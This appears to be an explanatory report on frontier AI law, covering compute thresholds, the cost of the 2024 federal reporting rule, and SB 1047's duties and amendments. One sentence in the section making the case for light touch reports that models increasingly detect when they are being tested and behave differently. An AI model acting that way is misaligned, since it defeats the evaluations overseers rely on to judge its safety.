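# Light-touch and precautionary regulation of frontier AI: what the laws cost developers, how industry responded, and what oversight remained

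## What light-touch and precautionary mean in frontier AI law

Frontier AI regulation governs companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such laws since 2024, and the US Congress is considering several bills. In arguments about these laws and bills, the two main labels are "light-touch" and "precautionary". Light-touch regulation mostly requires disclosure and lets developers choose their own safety measures. Precautionary regulation requires developers to prevent or rule out serious harm before any has occurred, or else face a penalty or be refused permission.

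People on opposite sides have applied these labels to the same bill. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic dangers and guard against them. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called it "light touch safety regulation" in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), and his office repeated the phrase in its press release on the bill's passage, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), a business association, later described one part of the bill, the duty of cloud-computing companies to vet their customers, as "industry-killing" in *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025).

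Wiener compared his bill with harsher ideas that he had turned down, including a state licence for each model, while CalChamber compared it with having no such bill. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, by professors who backed Wiener, called the bill light-touch because it prescribed no particular method of evaluating risk. Because the label depends so much on the comparison, it describes a law poorly. It is more useful to know which companies the law covers, what they must do, when the state can act against them, and what sort of cost follows.

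### Who the laws cover

After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), starts from foundation models, general-purpose models that take a great deal of data and computation to build and can then power many applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. The report's examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which newer models have long since overtaken. Such changes make it hard for legislators to draw the fixed line that a statute needs. Lawmakers have not settled on a name either. A US executive order of 2023 used "dual-use foundation models" and the EU uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", but LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that the terms are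 not synonyms.

Most laws set a compute threshold and apply to models whose training takes more arithmetic than that. Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as a multiplication. The 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and California's SB 53 of 2025 uses the same figure. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as much.

Computation has practical advantages as a regulatory threshold. Bommasani and colleagues assess thresholds by when developers can know the number, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. A developer budgets computation before training begins, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Test results are available only once the model exists, and user numbers only after release. A computation threshold also limits the burden, because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI,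 an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, only a few companies can carry out training runs of this size, and they do so once or twice a year.

Training computation is much weaker as a measure of danger. It is a rough guide to capability, and capability is a rough guide to risk, which is why *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a "very imperfect proxy" and advises against basing high-stakes decisions on it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better the longer it runs. A small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says it would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047. Computation used to run a model, known as inference, had become a second source of capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the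 existing regimes and finds that none imposes duties based on inference. The paper also lists four ways to reach frontier capability while staying below the training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of computation for inference.

It is also unclear which computation counts toward a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to produce artificial training data, or a training run that failed and had to be restarted. Two states with the same threshold could answer differently, so a model could be covered in one and not in the other. A fixed threshold also falls behind the frontier over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training computation at about six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier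 would equal a sixteenth of frontier training computation two years later. Developers report their own computation figures, with no independent technical check.

A law can also use training cost to decide which models it covers. The sponsors of SB 1047 added a $100 million floor during the session, because cheaper computing would otherwise have brought ordinary models under the bill. But a cost floor misses dangerous models that are built for less. CalChamber complained that computation and cost together made the bill both too broad and too narrow. Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto, saying that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

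Revenue thresholds serve a different purpose, which is to limit duties to developers that can bear them. SB 53 reserves its fuller duties for large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Bommasani and colleagues distrust general measures of company size, since a small firm can build a very influential model while a giant in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* records that some critics also fear companies will arrange their affairs to stay just under a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would look instead at what a company spends on AI research or computation, which tracks AI activity better than revenue does and covers the developer whatever its next model looks like. Combined thresholds are now common. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours binding federal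 standards, proposes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) to cover developers that have begun a 10^26 FLOP run and also spent $100 million on training in the past year. ARI says only the largest runs reach 10^26 today. Bommasani and colleagues would keep computation as an easy first filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look, which seems to be its best use.

### The ladder of duties

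These laws centre on the safety framework, a developer's written plan for finding and managing catastrophic risks. Companies wrote such plans before any law required them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review advised by more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that twelve companies published or updated theirs in 2025. Many plans contain "if-then" commitments, such as restricting access to a model if tests show it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The plans differ in the risks they cover and in what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

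A legislature can build on that document with duties of increasing weight.

1. Publish a framework. The developer writes the plan, posts it and must be honest about following it. The state does not judge whether the plan is any good.
2. Report incidents. The developer tells a public body when something has gone seriously wrong. The laws differ over what counts and how fast the report must arrive.
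3. Submit to an outside audit. ARI separates two jobs that the word can cover. An auditor may check whether the developer follows its own framework, or whether the framework is adequate in the first place. The second is far more demanding, because somebody must first decide what adequate means.
4. Refrain from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. This is the lowest rung on which the law can keep a product off the market, and nearly everything turns on the word "unreasonable". Wiener said that SB 1047 asked developers to reduce risk and not to eliminate it. CalChamber could not see when a release would ever count as reasonable if some chance of catastrophe remained.
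5. Obtain permission first. On the rung below, a developer may go ahead and the state must show that it was wrong to. Here the developer waits until the state agrees.

No American statute reaches the top rung of the ladder, though federal practice in 2026 has come close. An executive order in June invited developers to give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). By July, two people familiar with the matter were telling CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026), but a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Conner (2026),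 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, describes a de facto licensing system under a framework that the administration has not published. Without public criteria, companies cannot read what a permission rule requires of them, so the rule is more burdensome than its place on the ladder suggests.

### Liability after harm

A law can require little of developers before an accident and still impose heavy liability afterward, or the reverse. Anyone harmed by a model can already sue under tort law, the general law of compensation for injury, as Wiener reminded developers when they accused him of inventing their liability. A legislature may leave that law alone, or it may make developers pay for any damage however careful they were, which Wiener refused to do. It may also tie liability to the quality of a developer's safety framework, so that a careless plan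 counts against the company in court. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead proposes protecting developers who volunteer for private certification from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

Liability is attractive because it lets developers choose how to prevent harm. Anthropic (2024), the company behind the Claude models, told Newsom in a letter about SB 1047 that developers were better placed than most to work out which precautions prevent disasters, and that the law should reward results. It was warier of pre-harm enforcement, the power to penalise or stop a developer before any harm has happened. CalChamber objected to liability itself, comparing it to holding an engine designer responsible for every car that a stranger builds around the engine. In practice, Bengio and colleagues note, victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular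 design choice, since several companies usually stand between the model's developer and the person harmed.

### The case for precaution

The argument for precaution starts from the possibility of harm that cannot be undone. Bommasani and colleagues accept that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible damage. A court can order compensation for a data breach, but money is a poor remedy for an epidemic, and a bankrupt company may be unable to pay. If the worst harms from AI are like an epidemic, penalties imposed afterwards come too late for the victims and may be too small to deter developers.

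The case for precaution also assumes that developers, left to themselves, will do too little to prevent harm. Bengio and colleagues give the standard economic reasons. Much of the damage would fall on people outside the company, and a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Anthropic, which has an interest in fewer rules, still named catastrophic risks as the ones the market was least likely to handle well. ARI writes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that over the past two years all three leading companies have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, and that no outside standard prevented it.

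The remaining premise, and the weakest in the case of AI, is that officials can recognise the danger in time. Evidence of danger need not wait for casualties. As Bommasani and colleagues observe, nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. But they also found that experts disagree about AI, with some putting societal-scale harm decades away and others expecting it within months. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. That uncertainty is a reason for care, but a regulator who blocks every model that can't be cleared of this risk will block some harmless ones.

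### The case for light touch

Supporters of lighter rules first point to the limits of the science. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot offer the numerical assurances that older safety-critical industries give, and that success in tests does not reliably predict behaviour in use. Models have also become more likely to detect that they are being tested and to behave differently. A legislature that required a particular test would be choosing among tests that specialists do not yet trust.

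The next premise is that mistakes in law are slow to correct. The best models improve from month to month, while a major statute takes years. For example, lawmakers chose the compute threshold before o1 and its successors changed where capability comes from. Anthropic therefore preferred rules that require a safety process without dictating its contents. In August 2024 it wrote that detailed rules like those for aircraft might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", so by its own estimate the time for them may already have come.

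Developers also know far more about their models than governments do, so disclosure is a sensible place to start, and it is fairly cheap where companies already hold the information for their own use. Clumsy rules could even damage safety policy. Anthropic feared that the public would come to associate preventing catastrophe with burdensome or illogical regulation.

The weakness of light-touch regulation is that immature science undermines a company's own framework as much as it would a regulator's standard. Anthropic conceded that transparency alone would let a developer declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Light-touch regulation works as a safety policy only if someone reads the disclosures and can act on them.

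### The evidence dilemma

Both cases concern the risk of acting too early or too late, because policymakers must decide before they have good evidence about the dangers of AI. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma." Its first edition, in 2025, warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition warned more strongly that acting early could entrench ineffective interventions or even cause harm. Waiting may leave society unprepared, and a sudden jump in capability could make it too late to respond.

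Regulating too much and regulating too little may not be equally serious errors. A legislature can repeal a useless reporting rule, but the harm from a mass-casualty attack is permanent. However, early choices in technology policy tend to last, and the benefits that a bad rule prevents are easy to ignore because they are hard to see.

Legislators commonly soften the dilemma in two ways. They can start with duties that produce evidence, such as incident reporting, and base further laws on what they learn. Or they can write the heavier duty now but have it take effect only when a model crosses a stated danger threshold. Neither fully resolves the dilemma, because incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and a conditional duty depends on how well its test identifies dangerous models.

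### Five parts of the compliance burden

Someone who says that a law costs too much may mean any of five things.

Paperwork costs are the staff time and fees spent on writing frameworks, filing reports and hiring auditors. They are the easiest costs to count. The cost of incident reporting should stay small, since a developer bears most of it only when an incident occurs.

Changed practice covers only what a developer does because of the law and would not have done anyway, such as running extra tests or guarding its models more closely against theft. Wiener argued that the testing companies already did would substantially satisfy SB 1047, and Brookings makes a similar point about SB 53. If they are right, careful developers face little added cost, but they also become little safer in the short term. The main benefit would be to keep them from backsliding and bring other developers up to their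 level.

Delay is the time a finished model is held back from release. A 30-day review might require very little paperwork and still make the developer lose a month of sales and part of its lead over competitors.

Legal risk covers possible fines and damages, as well as the caution developers adopt when a law is unclear. A more detailed rule can reduce legal risk while adding paperwork, because it takes longer to follow but leaves less to guess. Wiener argued that SB 1047 would clarify what reasonable care required of developers, while CalChamber saw the phrase "reasonable care" as a new source of uncertainty.

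Effects on investment reach companies that the law does not cover. CalChamber predicted that SB 1047 would drive money to other technology centres, and some venture capital investors worried that SB 53 would indirectly raise costs for the start-ups they fund. These are often the largest costs that opponents claim, and the hardest to establish, because the estimate depends on what investors would have done without the law.

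## How compliance cost is estimated, shown on the federal reporting rule of 2024

Paperwork is the only one of the five parts of the compliance burden that governments routinely estimate. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a US federal agency that wants the same information from ten or more people or companies must first estimate how much time and money answering will take. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, made such an estimate for a proposed frontier AI rule that would have required developers of very large models to report to the government every quarter. The rule would have required almost nothing except reports, so its cost is about as easy to estimate as that of any frontier AI rule. Even so, BIS's estimate works out to between about $33,500 and $500,000 per company, depending on how many companies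 one assumes the rule would have covered.

### Hours, wages and companies

The Congressional Research Service's *Burden and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2024) sets out the standard calculation. An agency multiplies the number of respondents by the number of responses each gives in a year, and then by the average time a response takes. The result is the annual burden in hours, which a wage turns into dollars:

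annual labour cost = companies × reports per year × hours per report × hourly wage

The agency counts equipment and outside services separately, and keeps start-up purchases, such as a new record-keeping system, apart from running costs.

Labour costs need a similar split, because a company learns a new rule once and then repeats the work. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Will Rinehart (2025) describes how economists assessed new privacy rules for the state of California. After talking to people in industry, they estimated that one duty, a written risk assessment, would take each business 120 hours in the first year. They used an hourly wage of $56.40, the average for office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61), which put the first-year cost at $6,768 per business. They expected each later year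 to cost 15 to 30% of that. Over ten years, before discounting, the total is about $15,900 at the lower share and about $25,000 at the higher.

The choice of wage matters about as much. If lawyers did all 120 hours, the first year would cost about $12,100, and Rinehart calculates that outside cybersecurity consultants at $148 an hour would raise it to $17,760. But the number of companies affects the total far more than either. California's privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, and if all of them had to write a risk assessment, the first-year cost would be $354 million. A rule that covers fifteen companies can require many more hours from each and still cost the economy very little.

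This calculation leaves out most of what people dispute about AI laws, such as delayed releases and investors who go elsewhere. It also excludes work that the agency can show to be "usual and customary", meaning work that companies would do anyway. That is right for a developer that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities, though somebody has to judge what the developer would have done without the rule. The method values each hour at the employee's wage, but if the only engineer who understands a computing cluster spends a week on a questionnaire, the lost work on the cluster may be worth far more than that week's salary.

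### What BIS proposed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of powerful models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drafted its rule under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president gather information from industries that matter to national defence. The draft rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required a company to e-mail BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. It would have required the same of anyone acquiring a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster could finish a 10^26 run in under twelve days.

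BIS would then send the company questions about the training work and its security, the ownership and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The company would have 30 days to respond, 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven days to answer any further query. Once it had no more such activity to report, it would still have to confirm that each quarter for seven quarters.

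Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, called the reporting rule a common-sense measure that required little more of developers than an e-mail or two every few months. That describes the notification well, but answering BIS's questions could take more work because, as Bullock also points out, BIS could ask about more than the listed topics. The hours needed for each report therefore depended on what BIS chose to ask.

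Bullock expected some version of the rule to survive unless the next administration scrapped it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* accordingly refers to the reporting rule as repealed. But the Bureau of Industry and Security appears to have left it unfinished. In early 2026 a website that tracks federal rules still listed the bureau's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Regulatory Reform Report* does not include it among the actions that Commerce completed in fiscal 2025. No company ever filed a quarterly report under the rule, so nobody can check the estimate against actual compliance costs.

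### What 5,000 hours comes to

BIS estimated that the reporting would take 5,000 hours a year "aggregated across all new respondents", and judged that "between zero and 15 companies" were over the thresholds. It gave no wage or dollar figure and did not break the hours down into the number of reports and hours per report, so estimating a cost per company requires assumptions about the missing figures.

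With fifteen companies, each would spend 333 hours a year on reporting, or about 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly two weeks' work for one person. A year's reporting would cost each company about $33,500 at the lawyer's wage from the California assessment, $100.61 an hour, or $18,800 at the assessment's blended wage.

However, fifteen companies is the top of BIS's range. If the total stays at 5,000 hours and fewer companies share it, each one has to spend more hours.

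| Companies covered | Hours per company per year | Cost at $100.61 an hour | Share of a $100 million training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | $33,500 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 500 | $50,300 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 1,000 | $100,600 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 5,000 | $503,000 | 0.50% |

The 5,000-hour total might depend on the number of companies. If BIS calculated it by multiplying about 333 hours by fifteen companies, then with only five companies the total would fall to about 1,700 hours and the hours per company would stay the same. The notice is compatible with either a fixed or a varying total. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, took 333 hours to be the most that BIS expected of any respondent. If the total is fixed, 333 hours is instead the lowest per-company figure, because BIS allowed for at most fifteen companies.

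On either reading, reporting costs little compared with training. SB 1047 would have applied to training runs starting at $100 million, and developers carry out runs above 10^26 operations only once or twice a year, so it is reasonable to compare a year of reporting with one $100 million run. Even a company that bore all 5,000 hours itself would spend only half of one percent of the run's cost on reporting. The estimate uses lawyers' pay, and AI researchers may well earn more, but at $1,000 an hour, with the hours split among fifteen companies, each would still spend only $333,000, or a third of one percent.

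A serious objection to the rule's cost therefore has to rest on something other than wages, which could be legal risk or the loss of secrets. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* gives the penalty for failing to report as up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and the prospect of prison concerns executives more than a $33,500 bill does. The companies' trade groups raised the loss of secrets.

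### What the trade groups told BIS

The Chamber said its members, when surveyed, found the estimate too low. Each report would need people from computing infrastructure, model development, safety testing, business forecasting and the legal department. CCIA, which represents internet and technology companies, wrote in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. The Software & Information Industry Association, which has nearly 400 member companies, made the same complaint in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). According to Rinehart, TechNet, another technology lobby, also told BIS that the estimate was much too low.

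The complaint is plausible. If 83 hours a quarter are divided among the five kinds of team the Chamber listed, each gets about 17 hours, which is not much for assembling test results and getting lawyers to approve every sentence. But the Chamber, CCIA and SIIA offered no figures of their own, and a better one should have been available. In January 2024 BIS had sent a compulsory survey on the same subjects to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to, and those companies knew how long their answers had taken. The three groups did not include that number in their filings, and BIS did not cite it either.

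The trade groups concentrated on the schedule. The Chamber wanted annual reports, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted two a year. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions. Under the standard formula, moving to two reports a year halves the hours from 333 to 167, though the real reduction would be smaller because each report would have more to cover. CCIA also asked that companies with nothing new to say about a previously reported cluster or model be allowed just to confirm that it was still running. BIS had promised something like this in its explanation of the rule, but the draft legal text allowed it only for companies with no covered activity.

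CCIA and SIIA both objected to sending sensitive details by e-mail. CCIA wanted BIS to explicitly exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests, and SIIA asked the agency to clarify whether it would. A leaked account of how a developer guards its model weights could cost that developer far more than the paperwork, but the hours method does not count such a loss. BIS could have reduced the risk cheaply by using a secure website.

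Developers objected less than their lobby groups did. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for half-yearly reports and more time to answer, and OpenAI wanted BIS to ask only standardised questions relevant to national security. Neither opposed mandatory reporting. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, argued that quarterly reporting should go further (Chaudhry, 2024, *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*). It also wanted a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a register of large collections of chips.

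One dollar estimate circulated, but it came from outside frontier AI. Peko Wan, chief executive of the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X, told the trade publication PYMNTS that the rule could cost companies $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart repeats the range without showing how it was derived. At a lawyer's wage, it would cover 5,700 to 8,100 hours of work a year at each company, or three to four full-time jobs. That is more hours than BIS expected from the whole industry, and it seems like more work than the rule would require. Even so, the range is only 0.6 to 0.8% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

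### Asking language models for the hours

To fill the gap, Rinehart asked three chatbots, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, to act as compliance officers at a company subject to the rule and estimate how many hours compliance would take in the first year and in later ones. Claude's first-year estimate was 1,140 hours, Grok's was 380 and ChatGPT's was 280. At $100.61 an hour, these come to about $114,700, $38,200 and $28,200. The highest is about 0.1% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Rinehart ran the same exercise on two of the California privacy rules. He concluded that the models' cost estimates were consistently much higher than those of officials, which suggested to him that official figures are systematically too low.

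That conclusion does not hold for the BIS rule. ChatGPT's answer is below the official 333 hours and Grok's is only 14% above it. Those two average 330 hours, so the case for a large underestimate depends entirely on Claude's answer. The benchmark is also uncertain because it depends on the number of companies covered. Rinehart, like the trade groups, divided 5,000 hours by fifteen companies. If the rule had covered four companies and the total had stayed the same, the official figure would have been 1,250 hours each, and all three models' answers would have been below it. He also compared the models' first-year figures, which should include the work of getting started, with a BIS figure that does not separate the first year from later ones.

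The California results support him better, especially on recurring work. For the risk assessment, officials estimated 18 to 36 hours for each year after the first. Claude and Grok projected 150 to 240 hours and ChatGPT projected 40 to 150, all above the official range. For the first year, officials estimated 120 hours. Claude and Grok projected 400 to 580, but ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 included the official figure.

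Even agreement among chatbots would be weak evidence. No model had data from developers' time sheets for this rule, because none existed. Their answers presumably reflect what people have written about compliance in general, including estimates by lobbyists and consultants, so any bias in that writing would affect all three models. The wide spread in their answers is another weakness, since the highest for the BIS rule is four times the lowest. Rinehart took the idea from a study that used interviews to simulate 1,052 real people and then checked the simulations against what those people said, but his own experiment had no such check. He concedes that the estimates are "heroic" and calls them a gut check, which is fair, although the same technique later produced a cost estimate that became part of the debate over New York's RAISE Act.

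A chatbot may be more useful for listing tasks than for estimating how long they take. Grok went through the rules' specific requirements, and Claude added categories of work such as staff training and technical evaluation. An agency could show companies such a list and ask what is missing and how long each task takes.

### Errors in both directions

Official estimates of compliance cost can be far off. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 of the government's largest paperwork requirements in *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018). Agencies mostly based their estimates on data they already had, and officials used their own judgement where they had none. The Food and Drug Administration had assumed that a pharmacist needs five seconds to hand a patient a medication guide. After a distributor pointed out that some pharmacists have to print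 the guide first, the agency raised the figure to three minutes.

In 76 of the 200 cases, the agency did not convert hours into dollars, and BIS did not do so six years later either. Agencies that did convert them often counted only wages. The estimates for only 35 of 119 demands that employees would handle for their employers included benefits such as insurance and pensions. Adding a third to wages for benefits would have raised the cost of state employees' time on food stamp programme paperwork from $356 million to $474 million. The same adjustment would raise the fifteen-company figure for the BIS rule from $33,500 to about $44,600. Federal guidance has since begun requiring agencies to include benefits in wages, a change that GAO recorded in 2022.

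GAO also found arithmetic errors in both directions. The Agriculture Department understated the cost of a food-labelling rule by as much as $270 million and overstated the hours for the same rule by 171,444. The health department overstated another burden by about 12.8 million hours. The Transportation Department left 30 seconds out of a vehicle inspection task, which understated the burden by about 450,000 hours a year. GAO found these errors by redoing the calculations. It did not measure how long people spent on the forms, so its review cannot show whether agencies underestimate burdens overall. Omitting employee benefits does lower cost estimates, but the rest of the evidence points to carelessness more than to a consistent bias.

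Public comment is supposed to catch such errors but seldom does. GAO looked at 161 demands for information that agencies had opened to comment through a standard 60-day notice. Only 35 received any comments, and only 10 received comments about the burden estimate. The Niskanen Center (2025), a think tank, argues that the comment process is rarely effective and causes such long delays that agencies postpone or abandon collecting information they need. This is a problem for any policy that begins with disclosure, because a procedure meant to spare companies paperwork can also keep the government from getting the information.

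The tax authority used a better method, an annual survey that asks a representative sample of taxpayers how much time and money they spent on their returns. It uses the answers to forecast the next year's burden. Of the four agencies GAO examined, only the tax authority reported collecting original data of this kind. The survey is a large undertaking because there are millions of taxpayers, whereas BIS would have had to survey at most fifteen companies.

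## What SB 1047 would have required

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to guard their models, test them, hire outside auditors and keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk, while the federal reporting rule would have required them only to send in information. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed both houses at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. Some of its duties were tasks that a company could list and price, but the cost of others is much harder to estimate because they depended on what a court might later think of the company's conduct.

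### Which models the bill covered

The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, became responsible for the result if the work took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At a price of $100 million per 10^26 operations, that much fine-tuning would cost $30 million, so the $10 million floor would have mattered only once computing prices fell by two-thirds. From 2027 a state agency could change the computation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation.

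The bill would have cost developers little at first. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the bill's threshold at roughly ten times the computation used to train any existing model in its analysis for legislators, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

The duties all concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted, but not harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

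### Duties before training

The bill would have required the developer to write and publish a safety framework, called a safety and security protocol, before training began. The framework would have had to set out the developer's protections, its testing procedure and the conditions for shutting the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer could have blacked out trade secrets in the public copy, but the state's Attorney General could have asked for the full one.

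Writing the framework would have meant paperwork, and leading developers already wrote such plans. Following it could have required them to change their practices. A company can quietly drop a voluntary promise, but the bill would have required developers to implement their frameworks "as written" and to put senior staff in charge of doing so.

The developer would also have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats", the bill's term for skilled attackers with large resources. Leading developers already guarded their models to some degree, but stopping such attackers takes much more than stopping ordinary criminals, so this might have been the most expensive change the bill required before training.

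The last of these duties was to be able to promptly halt training and switch off every copy the developer controlled. A company that runs its model on its own servers can already do this at little cost. Developers who let anyone download their models had more reason to worry, since they cannot recall a copy. An earlier version of the bill referred only to "a covered model", and the final one added the words "controlled by a developer".

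### Duties at release and afterwards

Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model, and could have used it internally only to train and evaluate it or to comply with the law.

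These duties would have changed developers' practices and possibly caused delays, to an extent that depends on what developers were already doing. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), that he had modelled the duties on the practices of leading developers. The Assembly committee wrote that the risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". Neither statement covers the duties individually, and the word "claim" leaves open whether developers did what they described. Testing for dangerous capabilities was certainly common among leading developers, but keeping records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat every test would have been a higher standard.

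From January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire a third party to audit its compliance with the bill every year and publish a redacted report. This would have been a new paperwork cost, mostly in fees. METR, a Berkeley non-profit, had tested some OpenAI and Anthropic models for dangerous capabilities, but testing a model is a different job from auditing a company. The state's binding rules for auditors were not due until January 2027, so developers might have had to pay for a first audit without knowing what a proper one involved.

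The bill's state reporting requirements were also largely new. Each year, and within 30 days of a model's first release, the developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement of compliance. The developer would also have had to report a safety incident within 72 hours, such as the theft of a model's weights or a critical failure of its controls, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

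Together these documents would have taken more work than the federal reports. But even if one developer spent 5,000 hours a year on them, as much as BIS expected of the whole industry, the cost at a lawyer's wage would be about 0.5% of the smallest covered model's computing cost. Audit fees would be extra.

### Cloud companies and whistleblowers

SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on companies that might never build a model. Operators of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, the same threshold as in the federal rule, would have had to check any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model. They would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, keep the records for seven years and be able to cut the customer off. Cloud companies already need some of these details for billing, but judging whether a customer intends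 to train a covered model would have been new.

The whistleblower rules would have barred developers from preventing employees from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a violation or an unreasonable risk, or punishing them for doing so. The rules would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers. Developers would have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to each person who used it. The paperwork would have cost little, but it was not established practice. In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter asking for more openness about risk, and the Assembly committee quoted it at the start of its analysis.

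### What changed in August

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11 to 3 on August 15, according to the legislative tracker Plural Policy, on the condition that it include amendments Anthropic and others had sought. The table compares the final bill with the July 3, 2024 version.

| | July version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "reasonable care" to avoid it |
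| Risk that bars release | model "can cause or enable" critical harm | model "will cause or materially enable" it |
| Who receives reports | new Frontier Model Division, funded by fees | Attorney General, with no fees |
| Yearly statement | "under penalty of perjury" | signed, without that penalty |
| First required audit | 2028 | 2026 |
| Fines on developers | for any violation | only after harm or with an "imminent risk or threat to public safety" |
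| Court orders | only after harm or an imminent threat | no such condition |

The July version of the bill required reasonable assurance, which is a standard for the result, while the final version required reasonable care, which is a standard for how the developer behaves. The July version expressly did not require certainty, but developers had to name in advance the test results that would show a model to be acceptably safe. The final version required only a careful testing procedure. Because tests predict a model's behaviour in use poorly, this change meaningfully reduced developers' legal risk.

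The amendments also narrowed enforcement before harm occurs, though less than the row on fines suggests. If a developer missed the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident and no harm or imminent danger resulted, the July version would have let the state fine it up to a tenth of its model's computing cost, but would not have let a court order it to change anything. The final version would have removed the fine in such a case but let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, an order to comply. An injunction that delayed a product launch could cost the developer more than the fine.

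Other amendments made the bill stricter. They moved the start of audits two years earlier and extended the ban on using an unreasonably risky model, which had covered only commercial or public use, to use inside the company.

### The penalties on a $100 million model

SB 1047 capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for each later one. For a model that took $100 million of computation to train, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. The bill based this cost on market prices for cloud computing at the time of training, regardless of what the developer had paid, and excluded salaries and data. Fines for cloud operators started at $50,000 and were capped at $10 million for related violations.

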